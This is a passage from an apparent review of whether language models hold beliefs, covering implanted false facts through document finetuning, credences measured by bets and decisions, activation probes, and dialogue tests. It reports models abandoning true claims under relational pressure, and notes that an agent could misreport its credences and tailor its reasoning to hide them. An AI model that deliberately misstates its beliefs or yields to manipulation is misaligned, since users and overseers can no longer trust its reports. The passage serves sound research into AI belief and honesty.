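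Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates middle-layer activations into words the model is disposed to produce. They counted words such as "false" and "mistaken", which appeared much more often when the original model processed a false claim, but hardly at all in the newly trained model. So the internal evidence again looked more like belief than the behaviour under challenge did. One possible reason is that the lens detects only whether the model is marking a claim as false at that moment, and a model could fail to do so without being strongly committed to the claim.

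Their measure counts a model as not believing a claim if it says "according to the facts provided". That makes sense if the aim is for the model to treat the claim like something it already knew. But people can believe what they have just read and still cite the source as grounds for it. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt, which raised its scores on several tests. They warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the prompt, so the higher scores are weaker evidence of belief than the earlier ones.

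### Why an inference might fail

Suppose a model says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but recommends a hotel in Paris to someone who wants to visit the tower. The model may not believe that the tower is in Rome. It may instead believe this but reason badly, or it may have stored the belief in a form it does not use when answering questions about hotels.

To test for weak reasoning, a researcher can put the claim in the original model's prompt and ask for the same recommendation. If the model now suggests Rome, it can make the inference, so an edited model's failure needs another explanation. Slocum and colleagues made this comparison with a Llama model, which drew the right conclusions from claims in a prompt but generally failed to draw them from claims implanted with AlphaEdit. The failures were therefore due to the edits rather than to weak reasoning.

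The way a fact is stored can also limit its use after document training. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that models could often recall an implanted fact when asked, but did not use it in tasks where it was relevant. For example, a model might learn that European regulators prefer defensive programming but ignore this when rewriting some code. They got better results from documents closer to the task, such as ones about what European rules require of people rewriting that kind of code. This suggests that the original fact was hard to retrieve, but the new documents may also have taught the conclusion directly, so that the model did not have to infer it.

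For a cleaner test, the researcher could remind the model by asking, before it starts on the code, whether any regulations apply. If it then recalls the fact and uses it, it had the belief but the task alone didn't prompt it to retrieve it. The researcher should also give the original model the same conversation, including the recalled fact, because a model may follow whatever is in its context. If the original model does just as well, the test shows only that the trained model can retrieve the sentence. A model probably doesn't believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome if it can reason from that claim when given it as a premise, but still plans trips to Paris to see the tower after recalling the claim.

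People have divided beliefs too. The philosopher David Lewis once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. His explanation was that different parts of his belief system guided him on different occasions. Similarly, one of Slocum and colleagues' models used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

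Once Lewis noticed the conflict, he came to think that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast to southwest. To test whether a model can do the same, a researcher could show it its physics solution and its criticism side by side, ask which is right, and then set new problems of both kinds. If the model settled on one law and used it throughout, its earlier answers would look like divided beliefs that it could reconcile. If its answers still depended on how each question was phrased, there would be little reason to say it believed either law.

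## Evidence from choices: whether one degree of belief predicts what a model does

Two answers that seem to conflict may still come from one belief, if that belief and the speaker's aims together explain both. Philosophers and economists have long attributed beliefs to people by asking which beliefs and desires would explain everything a person says and does. Researchers can test models similarly by collecting many decisions that should all depend on the same belief.

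### Beliefs that make sense of behaviour

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring how strongly people believe something by what they would give up or risk because of it. He imagined a traveller at a crossroads who thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. The farther the traveller is willing to walk to ask, the less confident they must be. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved that anyone whose choices follow certain consistency rules chooses as if they had one set of credences and one scale of values. One such rule is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.

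Donald Davidson and David Lewis applied this approach to speech and action in general. They held that to interpret a person is to find the beliefs and desires that make the person most reasonable overall, given their circumstances. Daniel Dennett's version is the intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by assuming that it is rational and working out what it ought to believe and want. Dennett holds that the system has those beliefs if such predictions reliably succeed.

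Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert means tending to act, think and feel as extraverts do. Something in the brain produces these tendencies, but the trait is the pattern of tendencies, not its cause. Similarly, people who believe that plaid dungarees are hideous tend to say so, refuse to wear them, think less of a friend's taste for wearing them, and feel revulsion. Some of these tendencies involve conscious experience, so Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief\*" for a state that has all the others. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling accounts that include conscious experience "wide" and those that leave it out "narrow".

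A robot that assists nurses could have beliefs\*. Suppose someone moves the pills while the robot is out of the room. When it returns, it rolls to the old drawer, tells the patient that the pills are there, and starts a search when it finds the drawer empty. Attributing a false belief\* to the robot explains all three actions. Schwitzgebel thought that language models in early 2025 often did not behave this consistently. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse, so it probably had no belief\* about which was better. Models were already very consistent, however, about Paris being the capital of France.

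Like the inferential criterion, these views don't require a separate internal state for each belief, and they count the tendency to draw conclusions from a belief as part of having it. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) set out to measure beliefs from behaviour alone, and they used an inferential test. They checked whether models that accepted "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" also accepted "Blackbirds have wings".

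Interpretationism differs from inferentialism mainly in counting actions as well as reasoning. If the robot correctly works out everything that follows from the pills having moved, but still goes to the old drawer, its reasoning suggests that it knows they moved, but its behaviour suggests otherwise. A strict inferentialist could ignore the behaviour, though Brandom would not, since his strong inferentialism includes the actions that a claim leads to. Interpretationists also differ in attributing beliefs and desires together, because beliefs predict actions only in combination with desires, as Goldstein and Levinstein note.

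### Betting at a credence of 0.7

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers it a bet that wins *G* points if it rains and loses *L* points if it doesn't. The expected gain is

0.7*G* − 0.3*L*

At a credence of 0.7, a bet that wins *G* points or loses *L* points has a positive expected value whenever *L* is less than 7/3 of *G*. A model that cares only about expected points should therefore risk up to 23 points to win 10. If it reports a credence of 0.7 but refuses bets in which *L* equals *G*, the refusal implies a credence of 0.5 or less, so no single credence explains both the report and the refusal.

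However, the model may weigh losses more heavily than gains. If each point lost matters *k* times as much as a point won, the model should accept only when 0.7*G* is greater than 0.3*kL*, so it will refuse an even bet if *k* is above 7/3. A credence of 0.7 can then explain both answers, but only with an extra assumption about the model's preferences.

More bets can test that assumption. With *k* = 3, the model should risk 10 points on rain to win 13, but not to win 12. It should also refuse an even bet against rain, whereas a model that simply thought rain unlikely would accept it. If no value of *k* fits the choices, the reported 0.7 may have little to do with how the model decides.

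### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models on a larger version of this problem. They used 500 cases for each of three questions: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player is a werewolf in Werewolf (a party game about finding hidden enemies), and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. For each case they gave the model 16 separate prompts. In three they asked how likely something was, and in the other 13 they asked for a decision.

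Twelve of the decisions were really four decisions, each described in three ways. For kidney disease, they were:

| Screen if the probability is at least | Or accept a bet that risks 1 point to win | Or screen if missing the disease is this many times as bad as a needless test | Answer for a credence of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 19 | Yes |
| 10% | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| 20% | 4 | 4 | No |
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 | No |

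Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. For each decision *j*, the probability *P* of a "yes" had to fit the rule

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* log(*z* / (1 − *z*)), with β*ⱼ* > 0

The condition on β means that a higher *z* can only make "yes" more likely. Some such restriction is necessary because a single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rule were complicated enough. Smolin and Wilder estimated α and β from some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about likelihood.

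For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions. For the best models, a rule estimated from two of the subjects and two of the three ways of describing a decision also worked well on the remaining subject and description. The model's answer to one question about probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all its other answers together.

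The betting problem did appear in weaker models, which often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision described as a threshold. Their choices still rose and fell with *z*, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but do not hold them as probabilities. The problem largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model shown.

The thresholds are evidence that *z* measures credence and not something vaguer, such as how alarming a patient's profile looks. The strongest model changed its decision close to the probability in its instructions, and a vague sense of alarm would not explain why it changed there. But every prompt told the model to reason before answering, so it may have worked out a new probability each time and compared it with the threshold. In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model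 write several different pieces of reasoning about the same case and then asked for a probability several times after each one. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Much of what the 16 prompts measure therefore seems to be judgement the model formed while reasoning, not a belief it had already stored.

A simple program could also pass the main test by estimating the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and medical history and comparing it with whatever threshold it was given. Few people would say that the program believed the patient was ill, because it would do nothing else a believer would, such as warn the patient off certain painkillers. The 16 prompts all concern one proposition, so they show that a model acts on a credence but reveal very little about what the model infers from that credence.

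### What decisions add to stated probabilities

A model could also state one probability and act on another. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by asking models for a probability in one conversation and, in another, whether to diagnose the same patient with a condition, rule it out, or defer. The four tasks, with 200 cases each, concerned heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. The models were GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, and Llama 4 Scout.

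Their main measure is a conditional mutual information:

I(*A*; θ | *p*) = H(θ | *p*) − H(θ | *A*, *p*)

Here θ is whether the patient has the condition, *p* is the probability the model stated, *A* is its decision, and H is the uncertainty that remains. The measure is how much knowing the decision reduces an observer's uncertainty about θ when the observer already knows the stated probability. It does not measure how accurate the stated probabilities are or how often the decisions seem to suit them. If the stated probability captures all the relevant information the model used, the decision adds nothing and the measure is zero.

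For example, suppose a model outputs a 30% probability of illness for each of 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, and then diagnoses the illness in 50 of them. If 15 of those 50 are ill, the diagnosis is uninformative, because the rate of illness among them is still 30%. If 25 of the 50 are ill, and only 5 of the other 50, the diagnosis provides about 0.15 bits of information about whether a patient is ill. The model must then have responded to something about the patients that its stated probability did not reflect. An observer who also used the diagnosis could reduce the average squared error of their predictions from 0.21 to 0.17, or by about 19%.

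Yamin and colleagues found a value above zero for all 16 combinations of model and task. Taking the decision into account reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other three models. For two of those three, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average was not clearly different from zero. So the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities left out, but not much for the stronger models.

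Noisy reports would also make a model seem to know more than it says. If a model's credence is 25% for some patients and 35% for others, and it rounds both to 30%, its decisions will carry information that its reports lack, even though both come from the same credences. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this noise by treating each answer as an imperfect measurement of *z*.

The measure makes no assumption about what the model wants, so a model could report 0.7, refuse every even bet and still score zero. Yamin and colleagues therefore also tested whether choices shifted towards the actions that suit an ill patient as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly shifted this way in 9 of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in one, Llama on fever, while the other six results were unclear. Yamin and colleagues proved that a model that passes both tests behaves just like some roughly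 rational agent that holds the stated credences. They acknowledge that a sophisticated enough agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

The researchers also checked whether each model's probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model doesn't know whether a patient exercises, its probability of diabetes should be the average of its probabilities for patients who do and patients who don't, weighted by how likely each is. The models were usually much less consistent than a simple statistical predictor, and those that made good decisions were not necessarily more consistent. A model's stated probabilities can therefore guide its decisions fairly well while contradicting one another. In that case, the choice-based approach supports attributing beliefs to the model more strongly than the inferential criterion does.

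### Competing answers inside a model

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, also define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, but they look for beliefs in a model's activations. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B questions, often with a false claim. One prompt cited the BBC for the claim that New York is the capital of France, then asked what the capital was. The models reasoned in writing and then gave a final answer, which the researchers treated as the action.

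To follow the competition between "Paris" and "New York", they took activations from the model as it reasoned and inserted each into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted that activation towards Paris. An answer's belief dominance is the share of examined activations that count towards it. The true answer's belief dominance minus the false answer's is positive when the true answer dominates.

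The median difference on factual questions was 0.61 for Llama and 0.45 for Gemma when the prompt contained no false claim. A bare false assertion reduced it to 0.21 for Llama and −0.35 for Gemma. The source of the false claim also affected the difference, which for Gemma was −0.22 with an unreliable source, such as an anonymous Reddit post, and −0.40 with a reliable one, such as an encyclopedia. Differences were generally positive when the model went on to give the true answer and negative when it gave the false one.

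The researchers then added an activation for the losing answer at intervals during the model's reasoning. Across two kinds of question, this shifted the model's final scores towards that answer in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. A shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same, so these figures are evidence of influence but not full control.

Influence is only part of what belief requires. Belief dominance can show which answer has more influence, but it cannot distinguish believing a claim from going along with it. Gemma's lowest score, −0.49, came when the prompt told it to treat the user's input as authoritative. A person given those instructions might answer "New York", and have New York in mind throughout, without believing that it was the capital of France.

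### Belief and acceptance

Philosophers distinguish believing a claim from accepting it, which means acting as if it were true. A hiker may think that a stream is probably clean but treat it as contaminated and boil the water, because being wrong would mean days of illness. The same hiker would not boil the water just to wash muddy boots. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, take this distinction from Michael Bratman. What people accept varies with the stakes, while their beliefs should stay the same across contexts and respond to evidence.

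Friedman and Duede argue that current truth probes are too crude to distinguish belief from acceptance. Like beliefs, the claims a model accepts would guide its output, occur across subjects and be fairly coherent. Many internal states could therefore meet the standard requirements for belief and still be acceptances. Researchers would have to vary the stakes and the evidence to find out whether a state was a belief or an acceptance.

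This experiment needs care because raising the stakes should also change what a believer does. A model with a credence of 0.15 that a patient has kidney disease should recommend screening if missing the disease is 19 times as bad as a needless test, but not if it is only twice as bad. To separate belief from acceptance, a researcher could infer the model's credence from several decisions at each level of stakes, allowing for how bad each error is. If the model has a belief, the inferred credence should be about 0.15 at both levels, and it should rise at both when the researcher adds an abnormal blood test. If the model has merely accepted that the patient is ill because the stakes are high, its high-stakes decisions will fit a credence close to 1 and its low-stakes decisions a much lower one, and the blood test may make little difference to the high-stakes decisions.

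Smolin and Wilder have in effect run half of this experiment. Their prompts set four levels for how bad it was to miss the disease, from 2 to 19 times as bad as a needless test. A single degree of belief per case predicted the best models' choices well at all four levels, which counts against acceptance. The other half would be easy to add by giving the model new evidence about the same patient and checking whether all 16 answers change to match.

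### Whether to start with behaviour or look inside

Friedman and Duede conclude more generally that interpretability research should start from behaviour in varied settings. In an example they take from neuroscience, researchers had studied how some fish that sense their surroundings with an electric field respond to signals applied to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, the researchers realised that such signals mostly come from other fish communicating, while prey affects only a small area. They then applied signals to small areas and discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the prompts, the available tools, and how much of the earlier conversation the model can see. They would still study activations, but as a smaller part of the work.

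In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein gave nearly the opposite advice. Economists can get people to report their credences honestly by paying them according to a scoring rule. Under one such rule, someone who reports a credence of *x* receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² if it is false. If their real credence is *c*, they can expect

1 − *c*(1 − *x*)² − (1 − *c*)*x*²

The expected payment is highest when the reported probability *x* equals the person's degree of belief *c*, so honest reporting earns the most on average. But a language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. Herrmann and Levinstein added that models did not plan far ahead and could do little except produce text. However, researchers can read and change every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein concluded that researchers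 should look for beliefs inside the model.

The point about thin behaviour is much weaker now that models work as agents on long tasks. An agent that spends hours on a program chooses which files to open, what to test and when to stop, and the task itself gives it something to gain or lose. Ramsey's traveller suggests a way to measure its credences. Suppose an agent has instructions to finish as quickly as possible and has a credence of 0.7 that a bug is in a certain file. Working on the wrong file would waste 30 minutes, so the expected waste from starting on that file is 0.3 × 30 = 9 minutes. The agent should first run a test that settles the question only if the test takes less than 9 minutes. By varying the length of the test, a researcher could estimate the credence without offering the agent any money.

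Inferring an agent's beliefs from its choices works only if its actions follow from its beliefs and aims, and in some agents the connection is loose. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compares models' moves in games with hidden information to the best moves given the models' own stated beliefs. Where the moves depended on the situation, agreement was 0.19 above chance for Qwen and 0.17 above chance for Mistral, while OLMo did no better than chance.

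Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied gpt-oss-20b, a small model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. They also inferred preferences from the model's moves, but these preferences predicted only 45% of its moves in new positions when it reasoned first, and 29% when it had to move without reasoning. Guessing among the four directions would get 25%. By Dennett's standard, these results make a weak case for attributing beliefs and desires to this agent.

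Asking the model, or reading its activations, suggests that information about the wall was available but did not determine the move. An observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the model didn't know the wall was there. Examining activations is therefore useful for explaining failures, even when there is plenty of behaviour to observe.

Okcu and colleagues could predict from the agent's activations how settled its choice was, but editing the activations gave them little control over that choice. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. Adding a sentence endorsing the model's second choice to its written reasoning worked far better. This changed the preferred move in every case where the model gave its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability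 was 0.95 or more.

But written reasoning is also output, and an agent can tailor it to an audience. If an agent deliberately understated its credence that a program was unsafe, and chose every action to match the lower figure, its bets, decisions and reasoning would all agree. Only evidence from inside the model, or from a setting where the agent had no reason to pretend, could then reveal what it believed.

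## Evidence from dialogue: whether models keep, defend and withdraw claims

An agent that tailors its bets, decisions and reasoning to an audience still leaves a record of its claims, and others can hold it to them. The normative version of the inferential criterion starts from this fact and treats assertion as a commitment. The speaker must be entitled to the claim and must answer for it when others object. The same kind of commitment comes with believing something, even when the belief is never spoken. A model would meet this version of the criterion if it kept to its claims, defended them with reasons, and withdrew them when the reasons failed.

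### Keeping score

Brandom calls the tracking of commitments and entitlements scorekeeping. Each person in a conversation keeps a score for everyone, including themselves, and every claim or objection changes it. Suppose Ann and Ben are looking for Tibbles. This is Ben's score for Ann after each of four remarks:

| Remark | Ann's commitments | Ann's entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| Ann says that Tibbles is in the kitchen. | Tibbles is in the kitchen, and so is not in the garden. | Both claims, by default |
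| Ben asks how she knows. | No change | Neither, until she gives a reason |
| Ann says that she heard Tibbles's bell in there a minute ago. | As before, and the bell rang in the kitchen. | All three |
| Ben says that the bell has been in his pocket since breakfast. | No change | None |

Ann is now committed to claims that, on Ben's score, she has no right to make. She can withdraw them, give another reason for them, or argue that Ben has the wrong bell in mind. Her choice affects what she can say later. If she withdraws the claim about the bell and then repeats it to a neighbour, Ben can object that she had withdrawn it.

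Ann's claim about the kitchen commits her to Tibbles not being in the garden, even though she never mentioned the garden. Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that Brandom distinguishes what speakers acknowledge from what follows from their claims, whether or not they notice. What follows also depends on their other commitments. Someone who says that a berry is red is committed to its being ripe if they take it to be a raspberry, but to its being unripe if they take it to be a blackberry. A scorekeeper therefore uses a sentence's inferential role to work out how to update the score.

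### Following a rule and behaving regularly

Brandom rejects regularism, the view that following a rule is just behaving regularly. As with Kripke's strange version of "+", a regularity alone does not determine whether someone has made a mistake or followed a different rule, so we need a standard that behaviour can fail to meet.

An explicit rule cannot provide the standard by itself, because a speaker would have to interpret it, which leads to the same regress as with Dennett's chess player. Brandom instead locates the standard in how people treat one another's remarks. When Ben asks Ann how she knows, he treats her claim as something she has to defend, and he can do this without being able to state any rule. As Muhammad notes, Brandom concludes that no pattern in one individual's behaviour could be enough to give their states inferential content. If Brandom is right, a model could give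 excellent answers in every test of inference and still have no beliefs.

### The dispute over models

Brandom separates sentience, the conscious awareness that animals have of their surroundings, from sapience, the ability to understand concepts and to give and ask for reasons. In *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), Simonelli argues from inferentialism that a system could be sapient without being sentient. This position is natural for an inferentialist, who explains understanding by what a speaker can infer and answer for, without mentioning feelings.

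One objection is that a speaker needs senses to connect "red" with red things, as Brandom's strong inferentialism requires. Simonelli has an answer, having earlier defended hyper-inferentialism, the view that inferences between claims are enough. Simonelli argues that a theory of meaning becomes circular if it includes rules linking perceptions to sentences. Roughly, to say which perception entitles someone to say "That's red", the theory has to describe it as seeing that something is red, which already uses the meaning the theory was supposed to explain.

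In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) defends the opposing view that models only simulate assertion, and credits it to the paper named in the title. A chatbot can offer reasons, respond to objections and take claims back, but this may only be regular behaviour that happens to fit the rules, which for Brandom is never enough to count as assertion. Sambrotta adds that models lack accountability for what they say as well as sentience, so showing that understanding doesn't require feelings would not be enough to answer the critics.

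A system could be accountable without having feelings, because it could still have something to lose by being wrong. In the conversation about Tibbles, Ann loses entitlement, and a system could lose that without minding.

A better reply to the critics is that people do correct models, by rating their answers during training. Sambrotta answers that correcting a child means treating the child as having made a claim and as answerable for it, while training only adjusts the statistics of a model's outputs. The point about statistics is weak because it only describes how a model learns. A neuroscientist could describe a child's learning as changes in the strength of connections between neurons, and this wouldn't show that the child follows no rules. Raters also reward answers for being right or helpful rather than for being common.

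The point about answerability is much stronger. A rater typically marks a whole answer as better or worse without saying which claim was wrong. The model cannot dispute the rating, and nobody asks it to withdraw the claim after its weights have changed. Training may well make a model sensitive to norms, but it does not make the model answerable for what it has said. A user who objects during a conversation comes closer to making it answerable.

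Sambrotta also considers whether chatbots assert things on someone else's behalf, as a spokesperson does, and replies that usually nobody in particular is responsible for what they say. That reply seems hasty, since customers could reasonably hold an airline to a refund that its chatbot had promised. But the promise would then be the airline's, and it would not show that the model believes anything. Another proposal compares models to small children who are only beginning to make assertions. Sambrotta rejects it, arguing that models respond to which words go together and not even partly to norms of inference. This is partly an empirical claim, and the experiments in which models reasoned from implanted facts count against it.

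Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, takes a middle position that distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will also accept that Paris is in France, reject Lyon as the capital, and adjust when a user corrects it. Leighton counts this as genuine participation in language, although the model does not treat its claims as commitments that others can hold it to. *Asymmetric Communication* takes a more negative view, holding that models' outputs lead people to keep score while the models keep none. But a model does at least some scorekeeping when it tells a user, "You said earlier that you were allergic to nuts."

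Responsiveness is easier to test than ownership, and the tests so far mostly measure stability. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs*, Poibeau points out that a model could refer to the right things and still make unstable claims about them, and therefore focuses on commitment and accountability rather than reference.

### Basic claims under pressure

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether users could talk models out of very basic claims. It defines a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on. People tend to protect such beliefs even when they cannot answer an argument against them. For example, someone who hears a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5 will usually conclude that it contains a mistake, even if they cannot find it.

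The researchers used five falsehoods: that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, and that 2 + 2 = 5. Once a model had rejected a falsehood, they put up to 20 challenges to it, of four kinds:

- Epistemic challenges told the model that it was only repeating its training data and had no way to check it.
- Relational challenges appealed to friendship or trust, for example by asking the model to "take a risk" with the user.
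- Challenges based on concessions took something the model had admitted, such as being unsure of another claim, and demanded the same doubt here.
- Meta-argumentative challenges described how the model was arguing, for example by accusing it of conceding a point and then finding a graceful way to stop.

None of the challenges included evidence about the Earth, Spain or arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and eight newer ones in February 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Each model faced each falsehood in five separate conversations. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or openly suspended judgement in any of the five conversations.

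Every model gave way at some point. The older models typically gave way within three to eight turns, and relational pressure was enough for all eight. Some newer models identified the manipulation, rejected its premise, and held their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They gave way only after the researchers argued that a system trained on data cannot justify rejecting any claim, or criticised their style of argument.

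These results show that the failures can happen but not how often, because one failure out of five counts the same as five out of five. They also group suspending judgement with endorsing a falsehood, although suspending judgement is a much smaller failure. The researchers did not put people through the same conversations, so the experiment cannot show that models protect their basic claims less than people do. They also did not test whether models give up less basic claims more easily, so it cannot show that models protect their basic claims no more than any other claim.

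Sokol and colleagues conclude that models treat basic claims as open to debate, keeping them while they have a rebuttal and withdrawing them when they run out. In Brandom's terms, that is not obviously a fault, since a speaker who cannot defend a claim may lose entitlement to it. But the models gave in to objections that did not count against their claims. "You learned everything from data" is compatible with 2 + 2 = 4 and does not support 2 + 2 = 5. If it undermined the model's entitlement to arithmetic, it would equally undermine any reason the model had to trust the user. An appeal to friendship is not a reason at all, even a bad one, for thinking that the Earth is flat. The relational failures, in which models yielded to such appeals, are therefore the strongest evidence in the study against treating the models' claims as commitments.

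Some of the models may also have been pretending. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth was flat, it described ships that recede without dipping below the horizon and a sun that circles overhead. These descriptions fit a flat Earth, but a model could also produce them as part of a story. The researchers told models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded answers that openly did so, but they acknowledge that this cannot rule out undeclared pretence. A simple check would be to ask the model, later in the same conversation, how long to allow for a flight from Santiago to Sydney. The usual flat-Earth maps put these cities very far apart, so a model that believed the Earth was flat should expect a much longer flight than airlines advertise.

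Models with implanted facts often kept defending falsehoods when challenged, so holding on to claims more firmly would not by itself make a model a better candidate for having beliefs. A fairer test of commitment would give a model good and bad objections to the same claim and measure how much more often it withdrew the claim after the good ones.

### One answer under two challenges

Muhammad examined one conversation closely. In November 2025, Claude Sonnet answered the question "Should governments ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends?" in a short essay. Muhammad reads the answer as committing the model to four claims: adults should generally be free to choose their relationships, AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort", they also carry real risks, and governments should therefore regulate but not ban them.

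In the first challenge, Claude was asked to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". It accepted that these were serious concerns but still opposed a ban, arguing that governments regulate social media and dating apps without banning them. Muhammad objects that the appeal to free choice is weaker if companies are manipulating lonely people, and that Claude neither revised that appeal nor explained why the comparison with social media still held. The criticism is fair, although many human commentators argue as Claude did.

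For the second challenge, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies had found that AI companions increase social withdrawal and worsen mental health. Claude replied that these findings would conflict with its earlier claims and that a ban would become "more defensible" if the harm were severe and widespread. It described what a revision would involve but did not fully make one, and it never said outright that its claim about comfort had been false.

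This seems too harsh. Claude had no evidence that the studies existed, so a conditional answer was reasonable. The claim about comfort could also survive the studies, since a product can comfort some people while harming users on average. A more revealing test would be to give a model a real study it could check, then return to the topic ten turns later without mentioning the study. If the model still recommended companions for lonely people as before, it would not have withdrawn the claim.

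Muhammad considers the objection that people also hedge and forget what they said. Muhammad replies that people's lapses occur within a practice that can repair them, because others can remind them of what they said and insist on a real change. Claude, by contrast, is not bound by its earlier answers, and readers supply most of the continuity between them.

### A secret that nobody keeps

A guessing game tests whether a model keeps to a choice it has not revealed. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99, told it to choose one secretly, and had a second model try to identify it with yes-or-no questions. In another version, the model chose from ten named things, such as animals. After each turn, the researchers asked the model which item it had chosen, but did so in a copy of the conversation so that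 the question could not influence later answers in the main game.

Luo and colleagues counted how often the choice changed from one turn to the next. Separately, another model judged whether the public answers contradicted one another. The results without extra reasoning were:

| Model | Numbers: choice changed (share of turns) | Numbers: games with a contradiction | Named things: choice changed (share of turns) | Named things: games with a contradiction |
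|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 43% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 81% | 38% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 12% | 3% |

The choice changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o's supposed choice of number changed on more than 40% of turns, although its public answers never contradicted each other. This can happen because several numbers can fit the same answers. For example, if the list includes 57 and 83, and the model has said only that its number is above 50, it can switch between them without contradicting itself.

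The model may never have chosen a number. Nothing in the conversation records a choice, and at each turn the model may pick any number that fits the answers so far. In principle it could store a choice in its activations and use it on later turns, but the results suggest that these models did not do so reliably. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently help. It raised DeepSeek's rate of change for numbers to 54% and lowered Claude's to 71%. Luo and colleagues suspect that models overthink such a simple task. The models may instead have made their choice in private reasoning, which many chat systems discard before the next turn.

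Luo and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to play the number game. Before training, its choice changed on 37% of turns and it contradicted itself in every game. Penalising it whenever its probabilities for the ten numbers moved away from their starting values reduced the changes to 14% of turns, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Ordinary training on choices recorded in the earlier experiments, using only games without contradictions, reduced contradictions to 14% of games, but its choice still changed on 32% of turns. So a model can learn to keep its public claims consistent without keeping a stable choice behind them, or to keep its choice more stable while still contradicting itself.

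The game shows that a model can claim to have done something private, and defend that claim consistently for a whole conversation, when it may never have done it. This tells us less about beliefs than the paper's title suggests. "My number is 57" could be true only if the model had earlier chosen 57, whereas the truth of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" depends on facts about Spain. A model that forgets its number, or never chose one, may still have a stable belief about Madrid.

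### Who holds the commitment

To call two answers inconsistent, we have to assume they come from the same speaker. With a language model, the speaker could be the trained network, a single conversation, or the character the model is playing.

| Case | If the network is the speaker | If each conversation is a speaker | If the character is the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model tells one user that Spain's capital is Madrid and another that it is Barcelona. | Inconsistent | Two speakers disagree | Inconsistent if the same character gave both answers |
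| In the guessing game, one copy of the conversation gives the number as 57 and the next copy gives it as 83. | Inconsistent | Each copy can be consistent by itself | Inconsistent |
| A model says that the Earth is round, then plays a pirate who denies it. | Inconsistent, unless the pirate's claim is pretence | Inconsistent, unless the pirate's claim is pretence | Two characters disagree |

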